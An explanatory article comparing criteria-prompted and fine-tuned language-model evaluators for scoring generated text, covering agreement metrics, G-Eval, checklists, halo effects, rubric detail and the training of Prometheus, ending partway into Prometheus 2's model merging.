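# Criteria prompts versus fine-tuned evaluators for scoring text with language models: cost, consistency and reproducibility

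## Two ways to have a language model score text

A large language model (LLM) can grade text as well as write it. Given instructions, it can score a summary, a translation or a chatbot's answer, or pick the better of two texts. Researchers call a model used this way an evaluator or a judge, and they mostly use it to grade the output of other language models. There are two main ways to set one up. A team can use a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 as it is and write the quality criteria into the prompt, or it can fine-tune a model for grading by training it further on examples of graded text. The choice affects how much an evaluation costs, whether others can repeat it, and how far the scores can be trusted.

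### Why open-ended text is hard to score

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (NLG stands for natural language generation), give two reasons why generated text is hard to score: there is no single standard answer, and several qualities matter at once. A good news summary covers the key information, stays faithful to the article and reads well, but a fluent summary can still contain an invented fact. Human readers can weigh all these qualities, and their judgment remains the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, add that nobody can rerun a human evaluation exactly.

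Older automatic metrics take little compute but are crude. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, usually one a person wrote. If the reference reads "the company laid off 400 people", a summary that says "the firm cut 400 jobs" scores low. Later metrics such as BERTScore handle paraphrase better by using a small language model to turn words into vectors and measuring how close the vectors are. But BERTScore still needs a reference, and its single similarity score is little help in judging whether a reply is polite.

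Another approach was to train small neural networks on human ratings. COMET learned to rate translations this way, and ADEM learned to rate dialogue replies. These metrics depend heavily on their training examples, as Lan and colleagues point out, and carry over poorly to other tasks and criteria. Grading short stories, for example, meant collecting new ratings and training a new metric. This became awkward once a single chatbot could write stories, code and legal advice. *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing demand for "unified" evaluation, in which one evaluator can handle many tasks and criteria.

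### Prompting and fine-tuning

A criteria prompt gives the quality criteria to a general model that has not been trained specifically to grade, and asks for a verdict on each. The 2024 version of *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey by Gao, Hu and colleagues, contains a typical example. The prompt asks for a rating of a summary's consistency from 1 to 5, defines consistency as factual agreement with the source, and tells the grader to penalise invented facts. It then supplies the article, the summary and the required answer format, which is a rating followed by a rationale. The article reports that the footballer Andros Townsend came on as a late substitute, but the summary says someone else came on. The model gives the summary a 2 and explains the mistake. To grade fluency instead, the user rewrites the definition and keeps the same model. G-Eval, a well-known method of this type, also has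 the model reason step by step.

The alternative is a fine-tuned generalist evaluator: a model that someone has trained further on evaluation data so that it can grade many tasks and criteria. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) breaks the process into three steps:

1. The developers collect instructions, responses to them from a range of models, and an evaluation of each response. The evaluations come from human annotators or from GPT-4.
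2. They put this material into a fixed prompt template.
3. They adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it reproduces the evaluation when it receives the instruction and the response. Often it learns to produce an explanation too.

Prometheus, which grades against a scoring guide that the user supplies, is a prominent example.

A fine-tuned evaluator still takes a prompt, which may contain criteria. Gao and colleagues show that practice varies. Prometheus takes explicit criteria with every request. Auto-J's developers wrote 332 criteria for different tasks, but these shaped the training labels, and the user does not supply them. The two strategies therefore differ in whether someone has changed the model's parameters for grading, not in whether the prompt contains criteria.

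Some trained evaluators write no text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) distinguishes "generative" judges, which are either prompted or fine-tuned to write out a verdict, from "discriminative" judges, which turn an instruction and a response directly into a number.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

Both strategies can use either pointwise scoring or pairwise comparison. In pointwise scoring, the evaluator scores each text on its own. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts, sometimes with the option of a tie. Pairwise comparison suits differences that are too subtle for a five-point scale, but it requires more evaluations, since ten texts make 45 pairs. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn that the two formats may disagree. For example, an evaluator may give text A a 5 and text B a 4, yet pick B when comparing them side by side. It may also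 pick A over B and B over C without picking A over C.

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with a description of each score level. The prompt "Rate the clarity from 1 to 5" leaves the evaluator to decide what a 3 means. In a rubric, a 3 might mean that the main point is clear on first reading but some sentences need rereading. Users can put all the criteria into one request (joint judging) or send a separate request for each criterion (separate judging).

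### How to tell whether an evaluator is any good

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with labels from humans or another trusted source. Three measures of agreement are common.

Accuracy is the share of the model's verdicts that match human verdicts. It suits yes-or-no criteria and pairwise comparison, where humans have preferred one of the two texts.

Rank correlation suits pointwise scores. It measures whether the evaluator and the humans put the texts in the same order, and runs from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). Spearman's version uses the difference between each text's two ranks. Kendall's version counts pairs of texts. Four texts make six pairs, and if the evaluator and the humans order five of them alike and one differently, the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Rank correlation does not depend on the level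 of the scores, so an evaluator that scores every text exactly one point lower than the humans do still gets a 1.

Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa, deals with a weakness of accuracy. Suppose a human reader passes 90 of 100 summaries and fails 10. An evaluator also passes 90 and fails 10, though not the same ones. The two agree on 84 summaries: 82 that both pass and 2 that both fail. An accuracy of 84% looks respectable. But two graders who each passed 90% of the summaries at random would agree on 82% of them anyway (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

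κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so the evaluator is barely better than random guessing weighted towards "pass". An evaluator that passed every summary would have an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.

Flaws in the labels affect all these measures. Human graders have biases of their own and disagree with each other, so a low score can be partly due to the labels.

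### Consistency, reproducibility and validity

Agreement with humans is one of several properties of an evaluator. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too low illustrates the differences between them. The scale is consistent because someone who steps on it twice in a minute sees the same number both times. The measurement is reproducible if that person gets the same reading on a neighbour's scale of the same model, or on their own scale a year later at the same weight. But the scale is not a valid measure of body weight. Repeated weighings won't reveal the error, so finding it requires a second, trusted scale.

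Consistency is how reliably an evaluator gives the same verdict when it judges the same text again, or when the order of the options changes. Reproducibility is whether another team, or the same team later, can rerun the evaluation and get the same result. An evaluator can be consistent without being reproducible. For example, the provider of a commercial model accessed over the internet may change it without notice. Two runs on the same morning could then agree, even though last year's results could no longer be reproduced.

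Scores are valid when they measure the quality they are meant to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for using LLM judges, takes its definition from measurement theory in the social sciences, under which a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret the scores in relation to the concept behind them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes validity testable with two conditions. The verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't change the relevant quality, and it must change when a small edit does. A judge that gives every text a 4 meets the first condition but fails the second.

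A fixed correction works for a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos low, but not for an evaluator that favours long texts, because the evaluator's error differs from text to text.

The literature uses the term "reliability" inconsistently. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* contrasts reliability with validity, whereas *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the validity of judgments as one part of reliability.

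### What the surveys credit to each strategy

The surveys all distinguish prompting from fine-tuning, but they classify the two differently. Li, Xu and colleagues divide the whole field into prompt-based and tuning-based evaluation, according to whether the model has been tuned. Gao and colleagues divide it into four categories: prompting, fine-tuning, metrics computed from a model's internal vectors or probabilities, and joint work by humans and models. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat the distinction as a choice between a "general LLM" and a "fine-tuned LLM". Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, treat tuning and prompting as two sets of techniques for improving a judge, and a team can apply both to the same model.

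Gao and colleagues see flexibility as the main advantage of prompting, because users can say what they want in ordinary language and need only a new prompt for a new task. They also value the explanations that come with the scores, although most of the fine-tuned evaluators they list give reasons too. The drawbacks they name are prompting's cost, its biases and the opacity of proprietary models. Gu and colleagues also worry about privacy and about vendors changing the model behind the interface. Li, Xu and colleagues stress that small changes to a prompt's wording can shift the results.

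Gao and colleagues credit fine-tuning with low running costs, good reproducibility and the chance to counter known biases through the training data, for instance by shuffling the order of the texts in each pair. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* gives stability and consistency as the aim of training. Li, Dong and colleagues consider tuning especially useful where grading requires specialised knowledge. However, an evaluator trained on GPT-4's labels may inherit GPT-4's biases, and developers have to train again from scratch when a better base model appears. Gu and colleagues also warn of overfitting, where the evaluator does well on material like its training data and worse elsewhere.

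### Three differences that usually come bundled

Several of these advantages have little to do with training. Low running costs come from using a small model, and reproducibility comes from having a model's weights, the file of its parameters. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, store and run that file. The complaints about opacity and silent updates concern commercial interfaces, and a criteria prompt can be used with a model that has neither problem.

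The confusion arises because the literature tends to describe each strategy as a set of features that go together. Li, Xu and colleagues define tuning-based evaluation by whether the model is tuned, but then describe it as relying on open-source models. Gao and colleagues write of fine-tuning "smaller, open-source LLMs". *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) still recounts the field's history as a move from proprietary frontier models to dedicated open-source evaluators. That contrast combines three separate differences.

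| Difference | Prompting, as usually described | Fine-tuning, as usually described | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for evaluation | No | Yes | None, since this is the definition |
| Access to the model | Commercial interface | Open weights | Prompted Qwen3 (open); CriticGPT, trained from GPT-4 (closed) |
| Size | Large | Small, mostly under 14 billion parameters | Prompted Qwen3 with 1.7 billion; Self-Taught evaluator with 70 billion |

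The exceptions include two kinds of fine-tuned evaluator listed by Lan and colleagues, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained from GPT-4 on human annotations, and several evaluators built on open models of about 70 billion parameters. In the other direction, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* prompts four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, as judges with no evaluation training.

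Prompting an open-weight general model is the option most often overlooked. It lets a team rewrite the criteria at will and archive the exact model it used. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) notes that few studies have tested open models of different sizes as judges. Open models are also less common in practice, at least in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found GPT-family judges in 36 of 49 studies, and 27 of those 36 used no other family. Llama, an open-weight family, appeared in 8. Only 6 studies adapted the judge to medicine, and some of those did so through the prompt alone.

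If a study compares GPT-4 using a criteria prompt with a fine-tuned model of 7 billion parameters, all three differences are present at once, and the result cannot show which of them was responsible. The result can still help someone choose between those two models. To isolate the effect of training, a study has to hold the other two fixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does this by comparing six fine-tuned judges, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with the base models they were trained from.

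## The case for prompting with criteria

A team that wants to grade customer-service replies for politeness can put its definition of politeness into a prompt and have scores the same afternoon, without any graded examples to train on. If the scores are too harsh on informal greetings, the team can edit a sentence and rerun the prompt. Advocates of criteria prompts value this speed. They also expect the evaluator to improve whenever the underlying model does, because the same prompt can be reused with the next model.

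*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of gains from using a stronger model. When the same method was run on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, its Spearman correlation with human ratings of news summaries rose from 0.40 to 0.51. On a test of whether summaries stay true to their source, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.61. For chatbot replies, it barely changed, from 0.585 to 0.588.

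A newer model can also do worse with an old prompt. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran G-Eval's original prompts on later OpenAI models. On the news summaries, they got a correlation of 0.51 with GPT-4 Turbo but only 0.32 with the newer GPT-4o. With their own checklist prompts, the same two models reached 0.52 and 0.50, so GPT-4o could evidently do the task with a different prompt. A team using criteria prompts doesn't need training data, but it does need some human-labelled texts to catch a drop like this when it changes models.

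Prompted evaluators can be good enough to replace some human graders. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five prompting methods on four benchmarks that experts had graded. In several cases, a single prompt containing the whole rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

### How G-Eval turns criteria into a score

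Many later methods use G-Eval as their baseline. To score a news summary for coherence, it works as follows:

1. **Task and criterion.** The user explains that the model will rate one summary of a news article on one quality, then defines that quality and its scale. The definition of coherence (1 to 5) asks for a summary that builds from sentence to sentence, and warns against a mere heap of related information.
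2. **Evaluation steps.** The user adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model write the instructions. For coherence, the model wrote three: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.
3. **Form filling.** The user appends the article, the summary and a blank form with the entry "Coherence". The model fills in a number.
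4. **Weighting.** The final score is an average over all the numbers the model might have filled in, weighted by their probabilities.

Liu and colleagues call the second step a chain of thought, but its evaluation steps are specific to the criterion and stay the same for every text. The model fills in only the scores on the form and writes no reasoning about the particular summary.

The fourth step deals with two problems. Models tend to give the same number over and over, often a 3 on a five-point scale, and they usually give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many texts therefore end up tied. But a language model doesn't simply produce a 4. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or digit), and those probabilities contain more information than the digit it settles on. If the permitted scores are s₁ to sₙ and the model gives each one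 the probability p(sᵢ), then

score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

Suppose the model produces these probabilities for two summaries:

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.05 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.50 |

The weighted score is 0.10 + 0.45 + 2.00 + 1.50 = 4.05 for summary A and 0.20 + 1.05 + 2.00 + 0.25 = 3.50 for summary B. Taking only the most likely score would give both summaries a 4. The weighted scores differ because the second most likely score is 5 for A and 3 for B.

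This calculation requires access to the probabilities, which some providers hide. GPT-4's interface did not supply them when Liu and colleagues ran their experiments, so the researchers estimated the probabilities by sampling. They asked for the score 20 times at temperature 1, where the model draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, and used each answer's share of the 20 as its probability. If the answers for summary A matched its probabilities exactly, they would be one 2, three 3s, ten 4s and six 5s, which average 4.05. Real draws vary, and with A's probabilities, an average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.18 points. That is small enough to separate A from B in most cases, but too large to separate two summaries with true scores of 4.05 and 3.95.

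Liu and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514. The word-overlap metric ROUGE-L managed 0.165 and BERTScore 0.225. UniEval, an earlier evaluator whose developers had trained it for such tasks, reached 0.474. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

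| Version of G-Eval with GPT-4 | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| Without probability weighting | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| Without generated steps | 0.500 | 0.407 |
| Bare request for a rating from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.377 |

Weighting raised the Spearman correlation and lowered the Kendall correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the way Kendall's measure handles ties. If two summaries both get a 4, the pair counts neither as an agreement with the humans nor as a disagreement. Once weighting breaks the tie, the pair counts as one or the other. They conclude that the higher Kendall figure without weighting is misleading. That is plausible, but the Spearman gain is only 0.012.

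The last row matters more for the case for prompting because a prompt with no definition of the criterion and no evaluation steps already matched the trained UniEval. Most of G-Eval's accuracy came from GPT-4, and the careful prompt added 0.035.

Liu and colleagues also noticed a bias towards machine-written text. They used G-Eval to score summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5 that human judges had already compared. G-Eval gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores even where the judges had preferred the freelancer's version. However, the judges hardly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.07.

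### Three ways to arrange the criteria

G-Eval sends a separate request for each criterion, so scoring a summary on four qualities takes four requests, not counting any repeated sampling. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, also sends a separate request for each criterion and can use several judges at once. With three judges and ten criteria, it sends thirty requests per text.

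In *LLM-Eval*, Lin and Chen (2023) scored every quality in one request because they considered multiple prompts slow and inefficient. Their prompt contains a schema, a machine-readable template that names each quality and its score range, followed by the dialogue and the reply. The model returns the completed template. In their illustration, one speaker warns another not to give a cat too much cream, and the reply is "Don't worry, I only give a little bit as a treat." It gets 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. Using Anthropic's Claude v1.3, LLM-Eval reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.378 on a set of dialogue benchmarks, compared with 0.310 for the best earlier metric. The earlier metrics were not prompted language models, so the result shows that scoring the qualities together works, but not whether separate requests would have worked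 better.

CheckEval replaces ratings from 1 to 5 with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Lee and colleagues argue that such ratings are vague because a quality such as fluency combines several things and the boundary between a 3 and a 4 is unclear. To build the checklist, people first split each quality into parts, which for fluency are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They then write a few questions, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. GPT-4o adds questions on related points and more specific ones, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly, then removes any that are redundant or off the subject. The evaluator answers every question, and the score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

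Checklists mainly improve agreement between evaluators. Lee and colleagues ran 12 models on SummEval, including open-weight models of 7 to 123 billion parameters and three GPT models. The models' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09 with G-Eval's prompts and 0.48 with checklists. Among the three largest open models, the alpha with checklists was 0.67. Correlation with human ratings improved most for models that had done badly with G-Eval. It rose from 0.24 to 0.41 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.51 to 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo.

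The comparison is somewhat unfair to G-Eval, because Lee and colleagues used a single answer at temperature 0 instead of the weighted score. A checklist also measures something slightly different from a rating. When three people filled in the checklists for 20 summaries by hand, their scores correlated at only 0.69 with the original human ratings.

Checklists make a score easy to trace. In one example, a chatbot's reply scored 0.88 for naturalness because it passed seven questions and failed the one about whether each sentence related directly to the topic. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions suit long texts less well. If the first half of a report is clear and the second half is muddled, for example, neither yes nor no is a good answer to "Is the text clear?"

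Other researchers have developed many variants, and *AutoChecklist* (2026) packages ten published configurations in one tool. But *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve an evaluation.

### The halo effect and the argument for separate requests

CheckEval puts many questions into each request, grouped by topic. Many researchers would advise against this because of the halo effect: a rater who forms a good impression of one trait tends to rate the other traits higher too. Psychologists have studied this effect in human raters since Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. If language models do the same, a fluent summary will get an inflated score for factual accuracy whenever one request covers both fluency and accuracy. A judge given only the definition of accuracy has less opportunity to confuse the two.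 Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite this risk as their reason for making separate requests the default.

Judging criteria together changes some verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this by having open-weight models judge answers to medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark in which each answer has its own list of criteria. The models judged each criterion alone and then with the rest of the list, up to ten criteria in all. The largest model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, gave the same verdict both times on 89% of criteria, but only 36% of answers kept all their verdicts. The second figure is lower because a single changed verdict is enough to exclude an answer. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 89% chance of staying the same, all ten would stay the same about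 30% of the time.

The models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same request, so random variation cannot explain the changes, and the criteria must have affected one another. But the experiment does not show that the joint verdicts were worse, because it compared the two modes only with each other. Its remedy trains a model to make its joint verdicts match its separate ones, which treats the separate verdicts as the standard. Whether that is justified depends on how well they agree with human graders.

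The order of the criteria also affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score short stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, with all the criteria in one prompt. They rotated the list so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. A criterion's average score typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale between its best and worst positions, and by 0.80 at most.

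Shuffling the list and averaging the results is a fairly cheap fix. Xu and colleagues compared it with asking the same number of times in one fixed order. Shuffling significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The biggest gain was from 0.20 to 0.29, for the smaller of two OpenAI open-weight models on the stories. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones.

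Separate requests avoid this problem, but when a prompt contains a single criterion and describes each score level, the order of those descriptions influences the model's choice. On a five-point scale with the order balanced, a model should choose each position in the list 20% of the time. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chose the last position for 31% of the summaries and the first for 12%.

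### Does separate judging make scores more accurate?

If halo effects do serious damage, model judgments should match those of human graders more closely when each criterion gets its own request. The most direct test is *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November with 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages, including English, Spanish, Urdu and Yoruba. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better response or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice. Twelve models then judged the same pairs in four ways, with all five criteria in one request or one request per criterion, and with or without a written rationale before the verdict.

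Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for the three possible answers (first response, second response, tie). Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when it gave that answer with the share of true cases it caught. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because annotators called 95% of the pairs a tie on safety, so a judge that always answered "tie" would be 95% accurate.

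Scoring the criteria one at a time instead of together lowered macro-F1 by an average of only 0.2 points out of 100 when the judges wrote no rationales. When they wrote rationales, it lowered macro-F1 by an average of 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse. Writing a rationale raised the average by 1.4 points when judges scored the criteria together and lowered it by 1.5 points when they scored them separately. The 1.4-point gain came mostly from three weak models that often failed to return a usable verdict, but failed less often when they wrote a rationale. In the same joint setting, six of the other nine models did worse with a rationale than without one.

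It's not clear why rationales hurt in separate requests. They averaged 65 words there, compared with 33 otherwise. They hurt most on truthfulness, where annotators saw no difference in 72% of pairs. This may be because a judge required to write at length about truthfulness alone finds differences that don't matter to a human reader.

Parts of the design may favour joint judging. Mikhailov and colleagues chose their prompt for each language by its results in joint requests, then adapted it for the separate ones. The annotators also judged all five criteria in one sitting. The guidelines told them to treat each criterion independently, but if a halo effect still influenced their labels, a judge with the same halo effect would appear more accurate. Each pair had one annotator, each judge answered once, and the judges date from 2025 or earlier. These are reasons to doubt that joint judging is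 better when the judge writes rationales, but they give little support to the claim that separate judging is better.

Other comparisons point the same way:

- Dev and colleagues tested five language models on pointwise scoring. The whole rubric in one prompt reduced the average error most consistently, by 9 to 25 percentage points, and breaking the task up by criterion consistently did worse than simpler methods. Giving the model an itemised list sometimes helped small models or tasks with many criteria.
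- Lee and colleagues tried their checklist questions one at a time in a pilot and saw no noticeable difference, which is why they group them.
- Rao and Callison-Burch ran three 2026 models both ways on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. They wanted to compare these models with decision models, which are trained evaluators that return probabilities and write no text. Their main conclusions were the same in both modes.

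On this evidence, a team that wants accuracy has no general reason to pay for separate requests. Language models may well show a halo effect, but removing it this way does not bring their scores closer to human graders' scores.

Separate requests have a practical advantage for teams that change their criteria often. If a team adds a politeness criterion to a joint prompt, its scores for accuracy may shift too and no longer be comparable with last month's. With separate requests, the prompts for existing criteria stay the same. This qualifies the claim that criteria prompts are easy to edit, because a team that spends a minute editing a joint prompt then has to check every criterion in it again.

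### How much do detailed criteria help?

The case for criteria prompts depends on the model following the criteria. In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested this by varying how much the prompt explained about the criteria. They used eight datasets with human ratings, covering 34 criteria in summaries, conversations, stories and worked solutions to reasoning problems. The first prompt asked for a quality rating from 1 to 5 without naming a criterion. The second added the criterion's name, such as "Logicality". The third gave a full rubric, which defined the criterion and described each score.

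They measured agreement by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks:

| Judge | No criterion | Name only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Naming the criterion improved GPT-4 Turbo's result by 0.054, and adding the rest of the rubric improved it by only 0.001 more. Microsoft's Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone. The smaller Llama model was among the few that clearly benefited from the full rubric.

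A full rubric helped more when the criterion was unusual or the task was hard. Averaged over the judges, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.34 on one set of stories and from 0.35 to 0.39 on reasoning problems. On SummEval it made almost no difference (0.369 and 0.376). This makes sense because a model's training data contains a great deal about what coherence means, but the model can't infer from it what a particular research team meant by "surprise" in a short story.

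Murugadoss and colleagues also scored text without an evaluation prompt. They used the text's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds each successive word, and treated less surprising text as better. For fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with about 0.31 for the prompts. A judge could therefore appear accurate on criteria like fluency by rewarding text that resembles its training data, regardless of the rubric.

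This casts doubt on the claim that users can get a new evaluator by rewriting the criteria. Most benchmarks measure familiar qualities, for which the model's own notion largely matches the human definition. A high correlation on these benchmarks does not show that the model would follow an unfamiliar definition, such as a company's rule that a good reply never apologises. Murugadoss and colleagues left conflicts between the instructions and the model's own judgment to future work. A team with unusual criteria should write the full rubric and test it on texts where the unusual rule changes the correct score.

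One result from the same experiments favours prompting over fine-tuning. Prometheus 2, a model fine-tuned for evaluation, reached 0.266 with the full rubric. The models without that fine-tuning all did better with the same information, including Mistral's small general model, which reached 0.311. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.68 when judging whether solutions were logically correct, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.34. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be able to solve such a problem to grade solutions to it, which would explain why general ability matters so much.

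### Automatic prompt search

Writing a prompt by hand leaves open whether a different wording would have worked better. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of their joint prompt, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. That is a reason to let software test many prompts and keep the one whose scores agree best with those of human graders.

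AutoCalibrate, which Liu, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, searches for better criteria by showing a language model some texts with human scores and having it draft criteria that would explain the scores. It repeats this with different examples, keeps the drafts that best reproduce the human scores, and has the model revise them based on the remaining errors. HPSS, a method from 2025, searches more widely, looking for good combinations of prompt components such as the scoring scale, the criteria, the worked examples and their order. It uses a procedure modelled on genetic algorithms. The developers of both methods report better agreement with human ratings than they got from hand-written prompts.

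Dev and colleagues had less success with metaprompting, in which a language model writes the grading prompt, and with DSPy, a widely used program for optimising prompts. Both did worse than the plain rubric, often because they added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to synthetic validation data. AutoCalibrate may have done better partly because it learns from human scores. But collecting human scores removes some of the convenience of prompting, and a team could use the same scores to train an evaluator.

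## The case for training an evaluator

Training an evaluator takes more work than writing a prompt, but it gives the team a model it can keep. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) argued on this basis against using commercial models such as GPT-4 as judges. They objected that outsiders can't inspect a commercial model, that its owner can change it at any time, and that it is expensive. They estimated that using GPT-4 to grade four models in four sizes each on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. They proposed a small open-weight model trained to apply whatever rubric the user supplies, including unusual ones such as whether an email is formal enough to send to one's boss.

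A team can also inspect and keep a prompted open-weight model, so the case for training also depends on prompted open models grading too poorly. In 2023, they largely did. When Kim and colleagues prompted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to grade answers from the chatbot benchmark MT Bench, its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.226 with GPT-4's. By comparison, GPT-4's scores from separate runs correlated at 0.952.

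### Training Prometheus

GPT-4 wrote nearly all the training data for Prometheus, in a process with four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 detailed rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4 looked at four of these rubrics at a time, invented new ones and paraphrased them. After ten rounds there were 1,000.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that suited it, or 20,000 in all. A rubric about formality goes with a request for a letter, for example, and not with a maths problem.
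4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, and explained why each deserved its score. It also wrote a second top-scoring response to serve as a reference answer.

In the last step, GPT-4 wrote each response to match a score chosen in advance, and the dataset records that score. This gave the researchers 20,000 examples of every score, so a model can't do well in training by always guessing 3. They also kept response lengths similar across scores to avoid teaching the model that longer answers are better.

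Each training example has four inputs: the instruction, the response, the rubric with its five score descriptions, and the reference answer. Suppose the instruction asks for an email telling a manager that a project will be late, and the rubric concerns formality. The response opens with "Hey, bad news!" but gives a new date and a reason. The reference answer is a polite version of the same message. The model must write feedback, which might credit the clear date and criticise the greeting, followed by a fixed marker and the score, here a 2.

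Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on this data in two sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their best-known result is a correlation of 0.897 between the larger Prometheus model's scores and those of human graders, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. But the test had only 45 items, none of them about coding or maths. The 95% confidence interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the test was too small to show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 agrees more closely with human graders. Human readers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 59% of comparisons. They mostly faulted GPT-4 for being vague and Prometheus for being too harsh.

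Larger tests used GPT-4's scores as the standard and included the same base model without the training:

| Test set | Llama 2 Chat 13B, prompted | Prometheus 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.860 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.466 |
| MT Bench | −0.020 | 0.473 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.467 |

Training helped Prometheus on every set, but the model reached a high correlation only on Feedback Bench, which the researchers made the same way as the training data.

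The reference answer was the most important input. On Feedback Bench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.847 when trained with all the components, 0.745 without the rubric, 0.673 without the written feedback and 0.626 without the reference answer. Kim and colleagues explain that a grader given a good answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. This creates work that users may overlook, since somebody has to write a good answer to every instruction.

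### Merging a pointwise and a pairwise evaluator

Prometheus scores one text at a time. It can compare two texts by scoring both, but it often gives them the same score, so the researchers had to rerun it until the scores differed. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) wanted one model that could both score single texts and compare pairs.

Most of the data needed to train an evaluator for pairwise comparison already existed. Five responses to an instruction make ten pairs, and the existing scores determine which response in each pair is better. GPT-4 only had to write new feedback comparing the two. This produced 200,000 training examples.

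The obvious next step is to train one model on both datasets. Instead, Kim and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, one on each dataset, and averaged their parameters:

θ(merged) = α × θ(pointwise) + (1 − α) × θ(pairwise)

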